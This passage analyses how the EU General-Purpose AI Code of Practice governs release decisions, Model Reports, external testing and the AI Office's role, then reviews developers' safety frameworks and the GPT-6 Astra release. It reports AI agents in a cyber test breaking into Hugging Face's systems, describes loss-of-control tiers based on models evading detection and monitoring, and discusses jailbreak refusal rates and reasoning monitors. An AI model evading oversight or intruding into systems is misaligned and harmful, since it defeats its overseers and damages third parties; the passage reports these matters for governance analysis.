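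None of the four responsibilities includes the power to stop a release. Suppose the head of research and the chief risk officer disagree about the allowance for under-elicitation, and the model is acceptable only under the smaller allowance. Commitment 8 does not determine whose view prevails. The chief executive could side with the head of research, and the board committee might never discuss the matter, since it oversees the company's processes and not necessarily each release.

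The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (October 2026) examines how to interpret Commitment 8. It focuses on Measure 8.1, which most needs clarification, and includes a detailed checklist for companies. The study applies the usual methods of interpretation in EU law, which look at a rule's ordinary meaning, its purpose, and the surrounding text and related law. It also considers proportionality and *effet utile*, the principle that a rule should be read so that it has a practical effect.

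Under these methods, the risk officer probably has a right to be heard, but not a veto. Measure 8.1 mentions only support and monitoring. But an officer who cannot see the test results, or who learns of a release after the decision, cannot do this monitoring, so *effet utile* favours early access and a chance to object. The surrounding text also supports this reading. Measure 8.2 requires the company to give those responsible for risk enough staff, money, information and computing power. Measure 8.3 requires a healthy risk culture, whose listed signs include staff being able to challenge decisions about systemic risk and incentives that discourage excessive risk-taking. Proportionality is a reason not to require the same structure of a small company as of a large one.

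An officer who is overruled could also go to the authorities. Another sign of a healthy risk culture under Measure 8.3 is that the company does not retaliate against people who give the authorities information they reasonably believe to be true about systemic risks. The chairs and vice-chairs who drafted the chapter considered the existing legal protection too limited and, in their statement on artificialintelligenceact.eu, recommended that the AI Office set up a dedicated channel for AI whistleblowers, including anonymous ones.

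Some lawyers object to leaving such decisions to companies, however well the companies organise themselves. Palumbo (2025), in *Systemic Risk Management and the Constitutional Limits of Delegating Political Discretion*, bases this objection on the *Meroni* doctrine, which goes back to a 1958 judgment of the EU's Court of Justice. Under this doctrine, the EU legislature cannot delegate political choices, meaning choices that weigh conflicting interests and that a court cannot strictly review against objective criteria. In a later case about patrols at the EU's sea borders, the Court held that the legislature itself had to decide on enforcement powers that seriously interfere with fundamental rights.

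Palumbo argues that the AI Act lets companies and the Commission make political choices of this kind when they interpret vague terms such as risks to "society as a whole". The argument depends on treating a company's duty to assess its own product as a transfer of public power, which is questionable because companies ordinarily decide for themselves whether a product is safe enough to sell. The argument is more persuasive for manipulation, where people disagree about what counts as harm, than for biological weapons, where hardly anyone does.

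### Governments and outside testers

Measure 1.1 requires the Framework to describe whether input from external actors, including governments, influences the decision to proceed and, if so, by what process. A signatory can comply by writing that nobody outside the company has any influence. The requirement still has some use, because a company that lets a government agency comment on its releases must disclose this to the AI Office.

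Public authorities have a firmer role earlier in the process, when a signatory identifies risks. The signatory must take into account relevant information from the AI Office, the Scientific Panel that advises the Office, and other initiatives the Office has endorsed for this purpose. An authority can therefore make a signatory consider a danger it had overlooked, but the signatory still judges whether the danger is a systemic risk of its model and whether that risk is acceptable.

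Independent external evaluators are the only outsiders whom the signatory must normally involve before release. Appendix 3.5 requires their tests in addition to those run by the signatory's own teams. The evaluators need expertise in the risk in question, experience with model evaluations and proper information security, and they must agree to protect any confidential information they need to see. They must have no financial, operational or management dependence on the signatory. The Code does not explain whether a fee for the tests creates financial dependence. If any fee did, somebody else would have to fund all the testing, so the rule is probably meant to exclude evaluators who could not afford to lose the signatory as a customer.

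The signatory must give these evaluators adequate time, information and access. Where appropriate, access includes the model's internal computations and a version with as few safeguards as possible. The signatory may not store or analyse the inputs and outputs of their tests without their permission.

The evaluators cannot veto a release, even if they find that a model gives novices substantial help with a biological weapon. The signatory still decides, but when it determines whether the risks are acceptable, it must take account of the findings of the risk analysis, which includes the external tests. It can argue that a test was flawed or that its own safeguards solve the problem, but it cannot ignore the result. It must also explain in its Model Report whether and how the evaluators' input informed the decision.

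One of the two exemptions from external testing applies if the signatory cannot find qualified evaluators despite an early search, such as a public call open for 20 business days. A call of that length plus the 20 business days the Code considers appropriate for most tests takes eight weeks, so a signatory has to start looking long before the planned release. If the search fails, the signatory has to allow for the added uncertainty, which may matter little if the model is far below the next tier and a great deal if it is close.

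The other exemption is for a "similarly safe or safer model". The signatory itself judges whether its model meets the conditions and need not prove this to anyone before release. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) therefore overstates the requirement when it summarises the exemption as covering models "already proven comparably safe".

Outside testing continues after the model is on the market. Unless the model is similarly safe or safer, Measure 3.5 requires the signatory to give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the model's most capable version and to the corresponding version with the fewest safeguards. The signatory may not retaliate against evaluators who follow certain rules, and normally cannot delay publication of their findings by more than 30 business days. The evaluators have no say in the release,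 but they are well placed to discover that the signatory's finding was wrong, which could force a new assessment.

### Similarly safe or safer models

The exemption for similarly safe models is meant to concentrate the work on the most advanced models. In the talk *The EU Code of Practice*, Siméon Campos gives the example of a developer that trains Opus, Sonnet and Haiku (Anthropic's large, medium and small models) at the same time. If the developer can demonstrate that Opus is safe and applies similar mitigations to Sonnet and Haiku, it has little left to do for those two.

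The comparison has two parts. The signatory needs a "safe reference model", which must meet these conditions:

- it predates the Code, or it has passed the full assessment and the AI Office has received its Model Report;
- the signatory knows enough about its design, abilities and safeguards, which the Code assumes for the signatory's own models;
- there are no other reasonable grounds to believe that its risks are unacceptable.

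The signatory then compares the new model with the reference model. The new model must not create any materially different risk scenario, must score no more than slightly higher on relevant lightweight benchmarks, and must have no known differences that could be expected to make it materially riskier. The signatory must leave a safety margin wide enough to cover measurement errors and gaps in its knowledge.

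The signatory makes the comparison separately for each risk. A model could be similarly safe for cyberattacks, for instance, but need external tests for manipulation. The signatory must still identify the model's risks, determine whether they are acceptable and justify the comparison in its Model Report.

The AI Office only has to have received the report on the reference model; the Code does not require it to have read the report, agreed with it or approved the model. A reference model from before July 2025 needs no report. The drafters' examples of the most advanced models on the EU market at that time, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, are OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 Opus and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. All three could serve as references without having gone through the Code's assessment. They are of little use as references for today's leading models, which score much higher,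 but a developer could still use them for a small, cheap model.

If a signatory wrongly finds the risk of its large model acceptable, the mistake can spread, because the signatory may then release smaller models based on that finding without external tests. The condition about reasonable grounds offers some protection, because evidence that the large model is dangerous disqualifies it as a reference. A well-reasoned objection from the AI Office would probably count as such evidence. Once the large model is disqualified, the signatory has six months to find another reference or complete the work it skipped for the smaller models. The smaller models can stay on the market during that time, unless the same evidence also shows that their own risks are unacceptable, in which case Measure 4.2 requires the signatory to act.

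## What the AI Office is told, when, and why its approval is not needed

Under Commitment 7 of the Code, a signatory sends the AI Office its Model Report without being asked. The Office receives much other documentation only on request. For example, the Code's transparency chapter requires technical documentation for general-purpose models, but the Office must request it and state a legal basis and a purpose. *Code of Practice* (Zacherl, 2025), an unofficial online edition by one of the vice-chairs, reproduces the chapter's introductory note on this.

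### The reasons for proceeding

Measure 7.2 is the core of the Model Report. The signatory must provide:

1. a detailed justification for why the model's systemic risks are acceptable, including details of the safety margins;
2. the reasonably foreseeable conditions under which this justification would no longer hold;
3. a description of how it decided to proceed, including whether anyone outside the company influenced the decision.

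The invented signatory from the earlier example added 4 points for sampling error and 2 for under-elicitation to its novices' 22% success rate, which brought it to 28%, just below the 30% tier. Its Model Report would have to disclose these allowances and could not simply state that the model is "well below" the tier. The AI Office could then see that allowing 4 points for under-elicitation instead of 2 would have put the model in the tier.

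The Code does not define "detailed". According to one of its recitals, the detail in reporting should be proportionate to the risk. A signatory whose model is 2 points short of a tier should therefore give the Office a fuller explanation than one whose novices succeeded 5% of the time. Smaller companies may give less detail where their size and capacity make this necessary.

If one of the conditions in point 2 is met, the signatory has to update the Model Report and assess the model again. The example signatory might list the addition of web search, or a new prompting technique that raises the novices' success rate by 4 points or more. The duty to update and reassess gives companies a reason to list few conditions and word them vaguely. The damage is limited, because a signatory must update its Model Report after some events whether or not it listed them. An obvious omission would also be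 a defect in the Model Report.

The Code does not specify who in the company decides, but point 3 requires the signatory to describe how it reached the decision. Although Measure 7.2 does not mention internal disagreement, if the chief executive overruled the chief risk officer on the size of a safety margin, an account that left this out would hardly explain how the company decided.

### The evidence

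Measure 7.3 requires the evidence behind the justification. Samwald and colleagues list more than a dozen items, of which these are the most important for checking a release decision:

- how the signatory searched for risks, which ones it found, and how probable and severe it thinks they are;
- its assumptions about how people will use the model and build it into products, and how uncertain these are;
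- a comparison of each risk with the safeguards in place and with the model's abilities fully brought out;
- the results of all relevant tests, with the tasks, the scoring, the elicitation methods and, where applicable, a comparison with human scores;
- the access and resources that internal and external testers had;
- the safeguards, their limitations, and the measures against theft of the model.

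Comparing results with and without safeguards prevents a company from reporting only the more reassuring figure. In the version of the example where the model reached the tier, the Office would need both the 31% without safeguards and the 3% with them, because the lower figure depends on how well the safeguards work.

The signatory must also include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test, so that the Office can interpret the results independently. A low score on a biology test does not by itself show whether the model lacked the knowledge, the model refused to answer, or the testing software crashed. Random selection stops a company from choosing flattering examples.

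Five random samples can easily miss a problem with a test. If refusals or crashes spoiled 10% of the test runs, five samples would include a spoiled run only 41% of the time (1 − 0.9^5), while fifty would include one more than 99% of the time. The AI Office can ask for "a sufficiently large number" of further samples, and it probably should whenever a finding depends heavily on one test. The signatory must also provide any run that materially affects the understanding of a risk, even if it was not in the random selection.

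Measure 7.3 also requires the signatory to outline how it intends to develop the model over the next six months, how the capabilities of future versions and more advanced models may differ, and which new safeguards it plans. If the Office wants to influence a release, this outline may be more useful than the test results, because it concerns models that are not yet on the market. However, the Office cannot hold the signatory to these plans, because under the Code's recitals, information about future developments is subject to change.

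### The rest of the Model Report

Measure 7.1 requires a general description of the model, including its architecture, its training, the versions available, and how it differs from the company's other models. The signatory must disclose whether it uses the model to develop, oversee or evaluate other models. It must also provide the model specification, which sets out how the company intends the model to behave. The specification covers the principles the model should follow, how it should rank conflicting instructions, the topics it should refuse to help with, and the system prompt (the standing instructions the model receives before a user's message).

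Under Measure 7.4, the signatory attaches any available reports by independent external evaluators and security reviewers, as far as confidentiality allows. Attaching a report does not mean the signatory endorses it. If no external evaluator tested the model, the signatory must explain which exemption applied. Otherwise, it must explain its choice of evaluator.

Measure 7.5 covers developments that could change the risks from AI more widely, such as a new architecture that makes training much cheaper, or a model whose written reasoning is harder for humans to follow. This information could also help the Office understand other developers' models.

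Signatories may refer to documents the Office already has. They may also write a single Model Report for several models if the assessment of one cannot be understood without the others. They must not redact the copy for the Office, except where national security laws that apply to them require it. For instance, a US developer might have to withhold details of classified tests on nuclear weapons. The Office must treat what it receives as confidential under Article 78 of the AI Act.

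### The calendar for a first release

Suppose a company plans to release its first model with systemic risk on Monday 1 March 2027. It signed the safety chapter, and on 18 January it notifies the Commission that the model will cross the threshold of 10^25 operations. The latest dates for each step are then:

| Date | Step | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| 18 January 2027 | The company notifies the Commission of the model | Within two weeks of knowing that the model will cross the threshold |
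| 15 February | The company confirms its Framework | Four weeks after notification, and two weeks before release |
| 22 February | The AI Office has the Framework | Five business days after confirmation |
| 1 March | The company releases the model, and the Office has the Model Report or an interim version | By the time of release |
| 22 March | The Office has the complete Model Report, if it first received an interim version | 15 business days after release |
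| 1 September | The Office has an updated Model Report | Every six months for a company's most capable models |

The Framework must be confirmed by the earlier of two deadlines. In this example they fall on the same day, but many companies will have notified the Commission long before the release. In their notes to the *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the chairs pointed out that companies are unlikely to start a training run without estimating the computing power, because training runs cost so much. If the company had notified the Commission on 1 September 2026, it would have needed a confirmed Framework by 29 September, five months before the release.

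"Confirmed" means that the Framework has received the approvals that the company's own governance procedures require. The AI Office is not involved in these approvals. The Office may therefore first see how the company intends to judge its risks on 22 February, a week before the release, and it need not have any test results for the model at that point.

By 1 March, the company must have finished the full risk assessment and found the risks acceptable. It must give the Office access to the Model Report "by the time" it places the model on the market, for example by sending a link. It could release the model a minute after sending the link, without waiting for the Office to acknowledge the report, read it or reply. If the Office does not respond, that counts as neither consent nor objection.

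### The 15-day extension

To make releases easier, Measure 7.7 lets a signatory give the AI Office the Model Report up to 15 business days late. In the example, the full report could arrive on 22 March, three weeks after the model went on the market. The company must send an interim report without delay, with its reasons for proceeding (Measure 7.2) and any changes to the wider risk landscape (Measure 7.5).

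During those three weeks, the Office would have the company's conclusion but not most of the evidence for it. It would know the safety margins, because Measure 7.2 requires them, and it could spot an incoherent justification, but it could not check whether the tests supported the figures. Serious incidents have shorter reporting deadlines. If the company learned on the day of release that its model had contributed to someone's death, it would normally have to send an initial incident report by 11 March, 11 days before the complete Model Report.

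It isn't entirely clear whether the company may postpone writing the Model Report or only sending it. Commitment 7 requires a signatory to create the report before it places the model on the market, and Measure 7.7 only allows it to provide the report later. On a strict reading, the company should have the complete report on 1 March and can delay only sending it. But sending a finished report should not take three weeks, so the extension makes more sense if it also covers the writing. On either reading, the company must complete its tests and its acceptance determination before the release.

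The extension is available only if the AI Office considers the signatory to be acting in good faith. No other deadline in the calendar depends on the Office's opinion. If the Office refuses, a company that has not finished its Model Report has to postpone the release or break its commitment. However, the Code does not require the company to ask first. The model might already be on the market when the Office concludes, on 10 March, that the company is not acting in good faith and the Model Report is therefore overdue.

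The Code also does not define good faith. The Commission promised to assume good faith only at the start. William Fry's *EU Publishes Final Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* gives 2 August 2025 as the end of this grace period, which seems to be a mistake, since enforcement began a year later. Both dates are well before March 2027, so the company in the example would probably have to rely on its own record with the Office.

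### Updates after release

Measure 7.6 requires a signatory to update the Model Report whenever it must reassess a model after release. The trigger could be one of the conditions the signatory listed, a change in the model's abilities or use, a better testing method, or a serious incident or near miss with this model or a similar one.

If the problem comes from outside, the signatory has no fixed deadline but should complete the update within a "reasonable amount of time" after becoming aware of the problem. It then confirms the update under its own procedures and has five more business days to give it to the Office. A signatory that is slow to confirm the update can therefore delay the Office's copy, although at some point the delay stops being reasonable.

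A stricter rule applies when the company itself changes the model in a way that requires an updated Model Report, for example by training it further, giving it new tools or letting it use more computing power for each answer. The company must complete a new full assessment and the updated report before the change reaches the market.

The company must finish updating the Model Report before it makes the change, but it can send the update to the Office afterwards. Suppose the company wants to add web search on Monday 7 June 2027 and confirms the updated Model Report on Friday 4 June. The Office must have access by 11 June, four days after users got the new feature. The 15-day extension also applies to updates. If it runs from 11 June, the complete update could arrive as late as 2 July. The Office may therefore learn about a significant upgrade later than it would have learned about a new model,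 even though the upgrade may add more risk.

When a signatory reassesses its most capable models every six months, it must also update their Model Reports. It may skip the update if the model's capabilities, tendencies and tools have not changed since the last report, if the signatory will release a more capable model in less than a month, or if the model is similarly safe to a reference model for every risk. The second exemption leaves only a small gap, because the more capable model needs its own Model Report.

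Updated Model Reports and revised Frameworks must each include a changelog. Signatories must also assess at least once a year whether their Framework is still adequate and whether they have followed it. The second draft required them to give the Office their assessments of the Framework's adequacy within five business days. The final Code requires this only for the Framework and its updates, so the Office has to ask to find out when a company failed to follow its Framework. Signatories must keep records of their key decisions on risk so that they can answer such requests.

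### What the public sees

The public gets much less information than the AI Office. Under Measure 10.2, signatories publish summaries of their Framework and Model Reports, but only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or mitigate systemic risks. The summary of a Model Report must describe the risk assessment results and the safeguards at a high level. A company may leave out sensitive commercial information and anything that would make the safeguards less effective if published. It need not publish a summary for a model that is similarly safe to a reference model.

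Measure 10.2 sets no deadline, and the signatory makes the initial judgement on whether publication is necessary. Publication is probably necessary for the most advanced models, since outside researchers can hardly point out what a company missed if they don't know what it tested. But even a good summary may omit the size of the safety margin, so outsiders may not be able to tell whether a model passed comfortably or narrowly.

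### How the rules changed during drafting

The experts' first draft of the Code, which the European Commission's *Commission publishes first draft of General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence Code of Practice* (2024) announced on 14 November, gave the AI Office a larger role before release. Signatories would have sent the Office their reports before making the decisions those reports covered, in particular before release. Their Frameworks would have described when a decision needed input or authorisation from outsiders such as the Office. The draft allowed for such authorisation but did not require it. It also named the Office as a possible tester of models before release.

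The chairs received 354 responses to the first draft and revised it within weeks. The second draft, published on 19 December 2024 according to a European Commission timeline, moved the deadline for the Model Report to the time of release and only encouraged companies to send it two weeks earlier. The chairs explained that developers feared an earlier deadline might suggest they needed approval. The chairs also clarified that companies had to disclose whether outsiders had a say in their decisions, but did not have to give outsiders a say.

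The main differences between these two drafts and the final text are:

| | First draft | Second draft | Final text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model Report reaches the Office | Before the decision it concerns | By release, ideally two weeks earlier | By release, or up to 15 business days later |
| Framework | Updated as necessary before training | Ready before the final training run | Confirmed four weeks after notification and two weeks before release, whichever is earlier |
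| Outside authorisation | Framework describes when it is necessary | Expressly not required | Not mentioned; Framework describes any outside influence |
| Relation to internal documents | Same document as the company used for its decision | Reasoning that justifies the decision | Justification and description of the decision |
| Publication | Framework and reports, with redactions | Framework and reports, or similar documents | Summaries, as far as necessary |

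The first draft required companies to give the Office the same document they had used for their own decision. This requirement was dropped after respondents called it onerous and warned that it would harm internal decision-making. In the notes to the second draft, the chairs gave the example that legal departments might insist on strict approval before staff could research systemic risks. The worry is reasonable, because people write less candidly when they expect a regulator to read what they write. But the Office now reads a justification that the company may have written for the Office, perhaps after the decision. The company must also describe how it reached its decision, which only partly makes up for this.

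Developers also objected to publication, arguing that it was too burdensome and went beyond the AI Act. In response, the second draft let them redact more commercial information and publish a model card (a shorter document that many developers already release with a model) instead of the Model Report. It still proposed a target of publishing within five days of release.

The *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), by Nuria Oliver, Alexander Peukert and the other chairs and vice-chairs, followed in March 2025, after 336 responses to the second draft. It removed all numerical performance targets, and the chairs wrote that they had sharpened the reporting commitments instead. Its preamble gives the Office several roles, none of which involves approving a release. The Office receives regular reports, gives guidance on interpretation, and acts as a partner in dealing with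 new challenges. The Code should also enable it to assess compliance and give it enough insight into trends among the most advanced models.

The final text made the commitment to withhold a dangerous model firmer, though it reduced the Office's chance to check that commitment before release. The first two drafts mostly required a company to write down in its Framework when it would stop, whereas the final text directly commits signatories not to proceed unless they find the risks acceptable. The first draft also mentioned a cost-benefit analysis as a possible way to resume after a decision to stop. Measure 4.2 does not include this option, so a company can't justify an unacceptable risk by pointing to the model's benefits.

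The second draft would also have given the Office more influence over the standard for unacceptable risk. Companies had to set a tier at which each risk became unacceptable, at least without safeguards. Where possible, they were to define their tiers on a common scale and follow any guidance from the Office on the level of unacceptable risk. The final Measure 4.1 has no common scale and does not mention such guidance, although the Code's general recital on interpretation still refers to guidance from the Office.

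### Why there is no approval step

Article 56 of the AI Act provides for codes that contribute to the Act's proper application, and the chairs adopted this as a drafting principle. A code can therefore spell out the Act's existing obligations, for example by turning "assess and mitigate" into a list of tests, setting a schedule and requiring a written justification. Article 55 does not make release conditional on anyone's permission, so a code that required permission would add a new obligation.

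A licensing system also needs legislation that gives an authority the power to refuse a licence, sets out the grounds for refusal and the time allowed for a decision, and lets a court review refusals. The Commission has only the powers that the EU treaties and legislation give it. Under the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, any limit on the freedom to conduct a business must also be provided for by law, and a voluntary code does not meet that condition.

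The final Code does not forbid a company from promising in its Framework to wait for the Office's consent before releasing a model, though the company would have to disclose the arrangement. But the Office would have no duty to answer, and a refusal would have only the effect the company chose to give it. Putting such a promise in the Code for all signatories would also discourage companies from signing. Because signing is voluntary, a developer could avoid the approval step by staying outside the Code, as Meta has done, and release its models sooner than the signatories.

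The legal argument explains why the AI Office has no veto, but not why it gets the Model Report so late. A duty to send the report two weeks before release would have been a reporting duty, not a licensing requirement, and Article 56(5) of the Act expects participants in a code to report regularly on how they implement it. The first draft set an earlier deadline, and the final text requires companies to confirm their Framework two weeks before a release. The chairs therefore chose the later deadline for the Model Report, and their notes show that they did so to address developers' concerns.

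Those concerns had some substance. If the Office received every Model Report two weeks before release and objected to one, few companies would go ahead with the release, because the Office could investigate them afterwards. An advance deadline could therefore work much like an approval requirement, but without its safeguards, such as a time limit or a right of appeal. But an objection before release also lets a company fix a mistake before it harms anyone, which matters most for downloadable models because the company cannot recall them.

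Developers raised a similar objection to outside testing. According to the notes to the second draft, they feared a "de facto pre-approval regime" and argued that there were still too few qualified testers. Other participants strongly emphasised the need for sufficient, mandatory external tests before release but, in the chairs' summary, did not ask for a licence from the Office. The chairs sought a compromise by requiring tests only in certain cases, letting companies disagree with the testers' conclusions, and making the results due with the Model Report at release.

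When the final text was published, the safety chapter's drafters wrote in a statement on artificialintelligenceact.eu that it had required "difficult trade-offs" and dealing with "challenging legal constraints". The late deadline for the Model Report is consistent with such trade-offs, and the lack of an approval step is consistent with such constraints.

IAPP's *European Commission receives final version of general-purpose AI code of practice* quotes Boniface de Champris of the Computer & Communications Industry Association Europe, a technology trade group, who called the Code overly prescriptive and beyond the scope of the Act. He also argued that its higher regulatory burden put signatories at a disadvantage. This objection is hard to sustain for the release procedure as a whole, since the Act already requires developers to assess and mitigate systemic risks. It is stronger for individual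 duties that have no close equivalent in Article 55, such as the outline of plans for the next six months.

In a letter that Axel Voss published, a group of members of the European Parliament wrote that the Code narrowed the scope of the AI Act and created legal uncertainty. They also asked why nobody had consulted Parliament about significant changes to the final draft, when most developers had reportedly received the full text.

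The Commission wanted the AI Office to work closely with signatories during the first year so that they could continue to place models on the EU market without delay, according to BCLP's *The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. This informal contact also allows a company to show the Office its Model Report early. The final Code no longer encourages companies to do so, but a company that is unsure about a narrow result has good reason to, because changing a safety margin before a release is much easier than withdrawing a model afterwards.

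## What developers have decided since the Code took effect

Model Reports are confidential, so to judge how signatories apply the commitment not to proceed, outsiders have to rely on the companies' own frameworks, announcements and system cards (documents about tests and safeguards that many developers publish with a model). OpenAI's decisions are the easiest to compare with the Code because the company has published a summary of its Framework and, in the four months after the Commission's enforcement powers took effect, released three models it rates "Critical" for cyberattacks and shelved another.

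### OpenAI's two frameworks

OpenAI's safety policy, the *Preparedness Framework*, dates from 2023 and has two capability thresholds, High and Critical. OpenAI promises not to release a model at the High threshold until it has "sufficiently minimized" the associated risks. At Critical, it must also sufficiently minimize the risks during development, even if it plans no release.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* is newer and serves two laws at once. It is the public summary of the Framework that the Code requires, and it is also the safety framework that California demands under its Transparency in Frontier AI Act. When it published the document on 28 May 2026, OpenAI (2026) wrote that the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach. The governance framework sorts models into three tiers for most risks, and the upper two are:

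| Risk | Tier 2 | Tier 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber offence | Removes bottlenecks for small groups, for example by automating whole attacks on reasonably hardened targets | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many hardened critical systems without human help, or carries out novel attacks on hardened targets from a high-level goal |
| CBRN | Gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological or chemical threats | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the whole engineering or synthesis of a threat without human help |
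| Loss of control | Matches an expert on complex, sustained tasks and can reliably evade detection | Surpasses the best experts on most complex projects, and monitoring cannot reliably rule out that it is evading control |
| Harmful manipulation | None published | None published |

The Code requires measurable tiers for all four risks. OpenAI calls its approach to manipulation "exploratory" and thinks that monitoring after release may work better than testing before it. Even if OpenAI is right about the engineering, Measure 4.2 requires developers to show before release that a risk is acceptable, and monitoring after release can't do that. The full Framework that the AI Office receives could contain a tier for manipulation, but this is unlikely because OpenAI says it is still in the early stages of developing an assessment.

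The published tiers are described in words, without test scores. OpenAI sets cut-off scores in advance that indicate a model may have reached a tier, but the final finding is a "holistic judgment" on all the evidence. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) shows how the company chooses these cut-offs. To check whether the model could help experts create new biological threats, OpenAI used four tests built on unpublished laboratory data or similar material. In one, the model had to predict how mutations change the function of a human protein. OpenAI set the cut-off at 0.60 after internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts, and Astra scored 0.40. OpenAI describes the cut-offs as preliminary and difficult to set.

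Three of the four tests were new, and OpenAI retired two older ones at the same time. A company that changes its tests while assessing a model could be choosing the ones it expects the model to pass. The change made no difference here, because Astra also scored far below the cut-offs on the retired tests (0% against a cut-off of 30% on one, and 11% against 90% on the other).

Under OpenAI's safety margin, the company may treat a model as having reached a threshold if it cannot rule this out, and it regards test results as the minimum the model can do. This is a cautious way to assign a model to a tier, but it does not determine how good the safeguards for that tier must be. The Code requires the safety margin to cover uncertainty about safeguards as well.

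At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leadership approves or rejects the recommendation, and a board committee oversees these decisions. OpenAI Ireland Limited is the legally responsible company for the EU, and its directors oversee systemic risk, but the governance framework does not expressly give them the power to stop a release. The Code allows this arrangement because it leaves the final decision to the company's own arrangements, but the people who decide may work for a different company from the one that answers to the Commission.

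The governance framework also seems narrower than Measure 4.2. In it, OpenAI promises not to deploy a model whose remaining risk is unacceptable, but the framework covers internal use only "in some cases". Measure 4.2 applies to development and all use. The Preparedness Framework's rule on safeguards during development fills part of this gap, but only for models at the Critical threshold.

### What happens when a competitor goes first

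The 2025 version of the Preparedness Framework lets OpenAI lower its safeguards if another developer releases a model with High or Critical capabilities and without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the competitor's. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that OpenAI said in August 2026 that it was rewriting its safety rules, so the clause may not last.

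Other signatories have made similar reservations. The May 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* allowed the company to lower its required safeguards if a competitor passed a threshold without equivalent ones, since Anthropic's contribution to the risk would then be small. Under that version, the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer made release decisions. In February 2026 Anthropic replaced the policy with one that separates what it will do on its own from what it thinks the industry should do, and dropped its promise to pause unilaterally if its safeguards fell short.

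The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* sets "critical capability levels" for misuse, including harmful manipulation, and for AI research. A model that reaches one of these levels needs a review of its safety case before external release. Google DeepMind also points out that its safeguards do less good if other developers don't adopt similar ones.

xAI took a different approach in its *Risk Management Framework* of August 2025. It set numerical limits on the behaviour of the finished model, such as answering fewer than 1 in 20 restricted requests about weapons and similar dangers. Such a limit is easy to check, but it depends entirely on which requests the testers try.

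Measure 4.2 has no exception for competition. The invented signatory from earlier has safeguards that cut novices' success on the laboratory task from 31% to 3%. If it removed them after a competitor published an equally capable model for download without safeguards, the success rate of novices using the signatory's model would rise about tenfold. The signatory could argue that this changes little because any novice can already get the competitor's model, but the commitment concerns the risks stemming from the signatory's own model.

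The signatory also could not claim that its model is similarly safe to the competitor's, because a dangerous model without safeguards does not qualify as a safe reference model.

A signatory could more promisingly write the comparison into its acceptance criteria, which Measure 4.1 lets it set. It could define a risk as acceptable if the model adds little to what people can already do. It would then have to justify this criterion in a revised Framework, and the AI Office could object that small additions accumulate. A company would therefore break Measure 4.2 if it relied on a competitor clause without making a new acceptance determination, but having the clause does not in itself break the Code.

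OpenAI's governance framework contains no such clause. If OpenAI lowered its safeguards under the Preparedness Framework, it would still have to find the remaining risk acceptable under the governance framework.

### Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic announced the model Claude Mythos Preview and decided not to offer it to the general public. It gave access through Project Glasswing to a group of large technology companies and to organisations that maintain important software. Anthropic explained that the model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that defenders needed time to repair their systems before attackers had similar tools.

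Measure 4.2 lists restricting access as one of the steps for a model whose risks a signatory has not found acceptable. Anthropic did not present its restriction as such a step. It cited the danger of cyberattacks, and wrote in the system card that its Responsible Scaling Policy had not required the restriction. The decision came four months before the Commission could enforce the AI Act's duties on these models.

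A restricted release can still trigger those duties. Under EU law, a company can place a product on the market by supplying it to a single customer, even free of charge, if it does so in the course of business. Anthropic therefore had to give the AI Office a Model Report if any organisation in the EU received access on those terms, but not if it left the EU out altogether. Anthropic published a system card that covers much of what a public summary of a Model Report would contain, but it does not appear to have published a summary under that name.

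### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI was more explicit about its reasoning when it faced a similar problem. On 7 August 2026, it disclosed in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that its unreleased model Astra had reached the Critical threshold. On 1 September, it confirmed in *Path to Astra* (2026) that the model had reached the threshold and declared the safeguards sufficient for release. Astra was released two days later.

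OpenAI had delayed parts of the work in the meantime. Some of the delay came from a separate incident in which AI agents in an OpenAI cyber test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Astra was not involved, but OpenAI paused some training for two weeks, including some for Astra. It also held back its largest run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) until 28 August, when new security requirements were in place.

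The evidence for the Critical rating is strong. OpenAI's experts gave Astra the source code of a widely used browser and supervised it without offering ideas. After 29 hours, it had found previously unknown flaws and combined them into a working attack on a version that lacked some of the usual protections. It needed another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the official release. Irregular, an outside security company, found that Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges involving real software and hardware, compared with 34 for OpenAI's previous leading model, GPT-5.6 Sol. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. OpenAI could have cited this to support a lower rating, but it chose the more cautious one.

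With the capability conceded, the case for release depended on the safeguards. OpenAI considered two dangers, that criminals would misuse Astra and that Astra would attack systems without anyone asking it to. It relied mainly on these measures:

- Training to refuse harmful requests. Astra refused 91.5% of the requests in a set of cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol.
- Classifiers (smaller models that check content), which block dangerous answers that get past the refusals.
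- Monitoring of Astra's written reasoning and actions, which can pause or end a task if the model seems to exceed its instructions.
- Restricted access. Only a small group of testers initially got the most advanced cyber features, as Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) also reported.

In its template, METR recommends a similar measure to the last one, requiring developers to verify users' identities before giving them advanced cyber abilities. Under the standard settings, Astra completed 2.4% of requests to write a proof-of-concept exploit, which shows that a flaw is usable, compared with 92% for verified defenders in OpenAI's Daybreak Blue programme.

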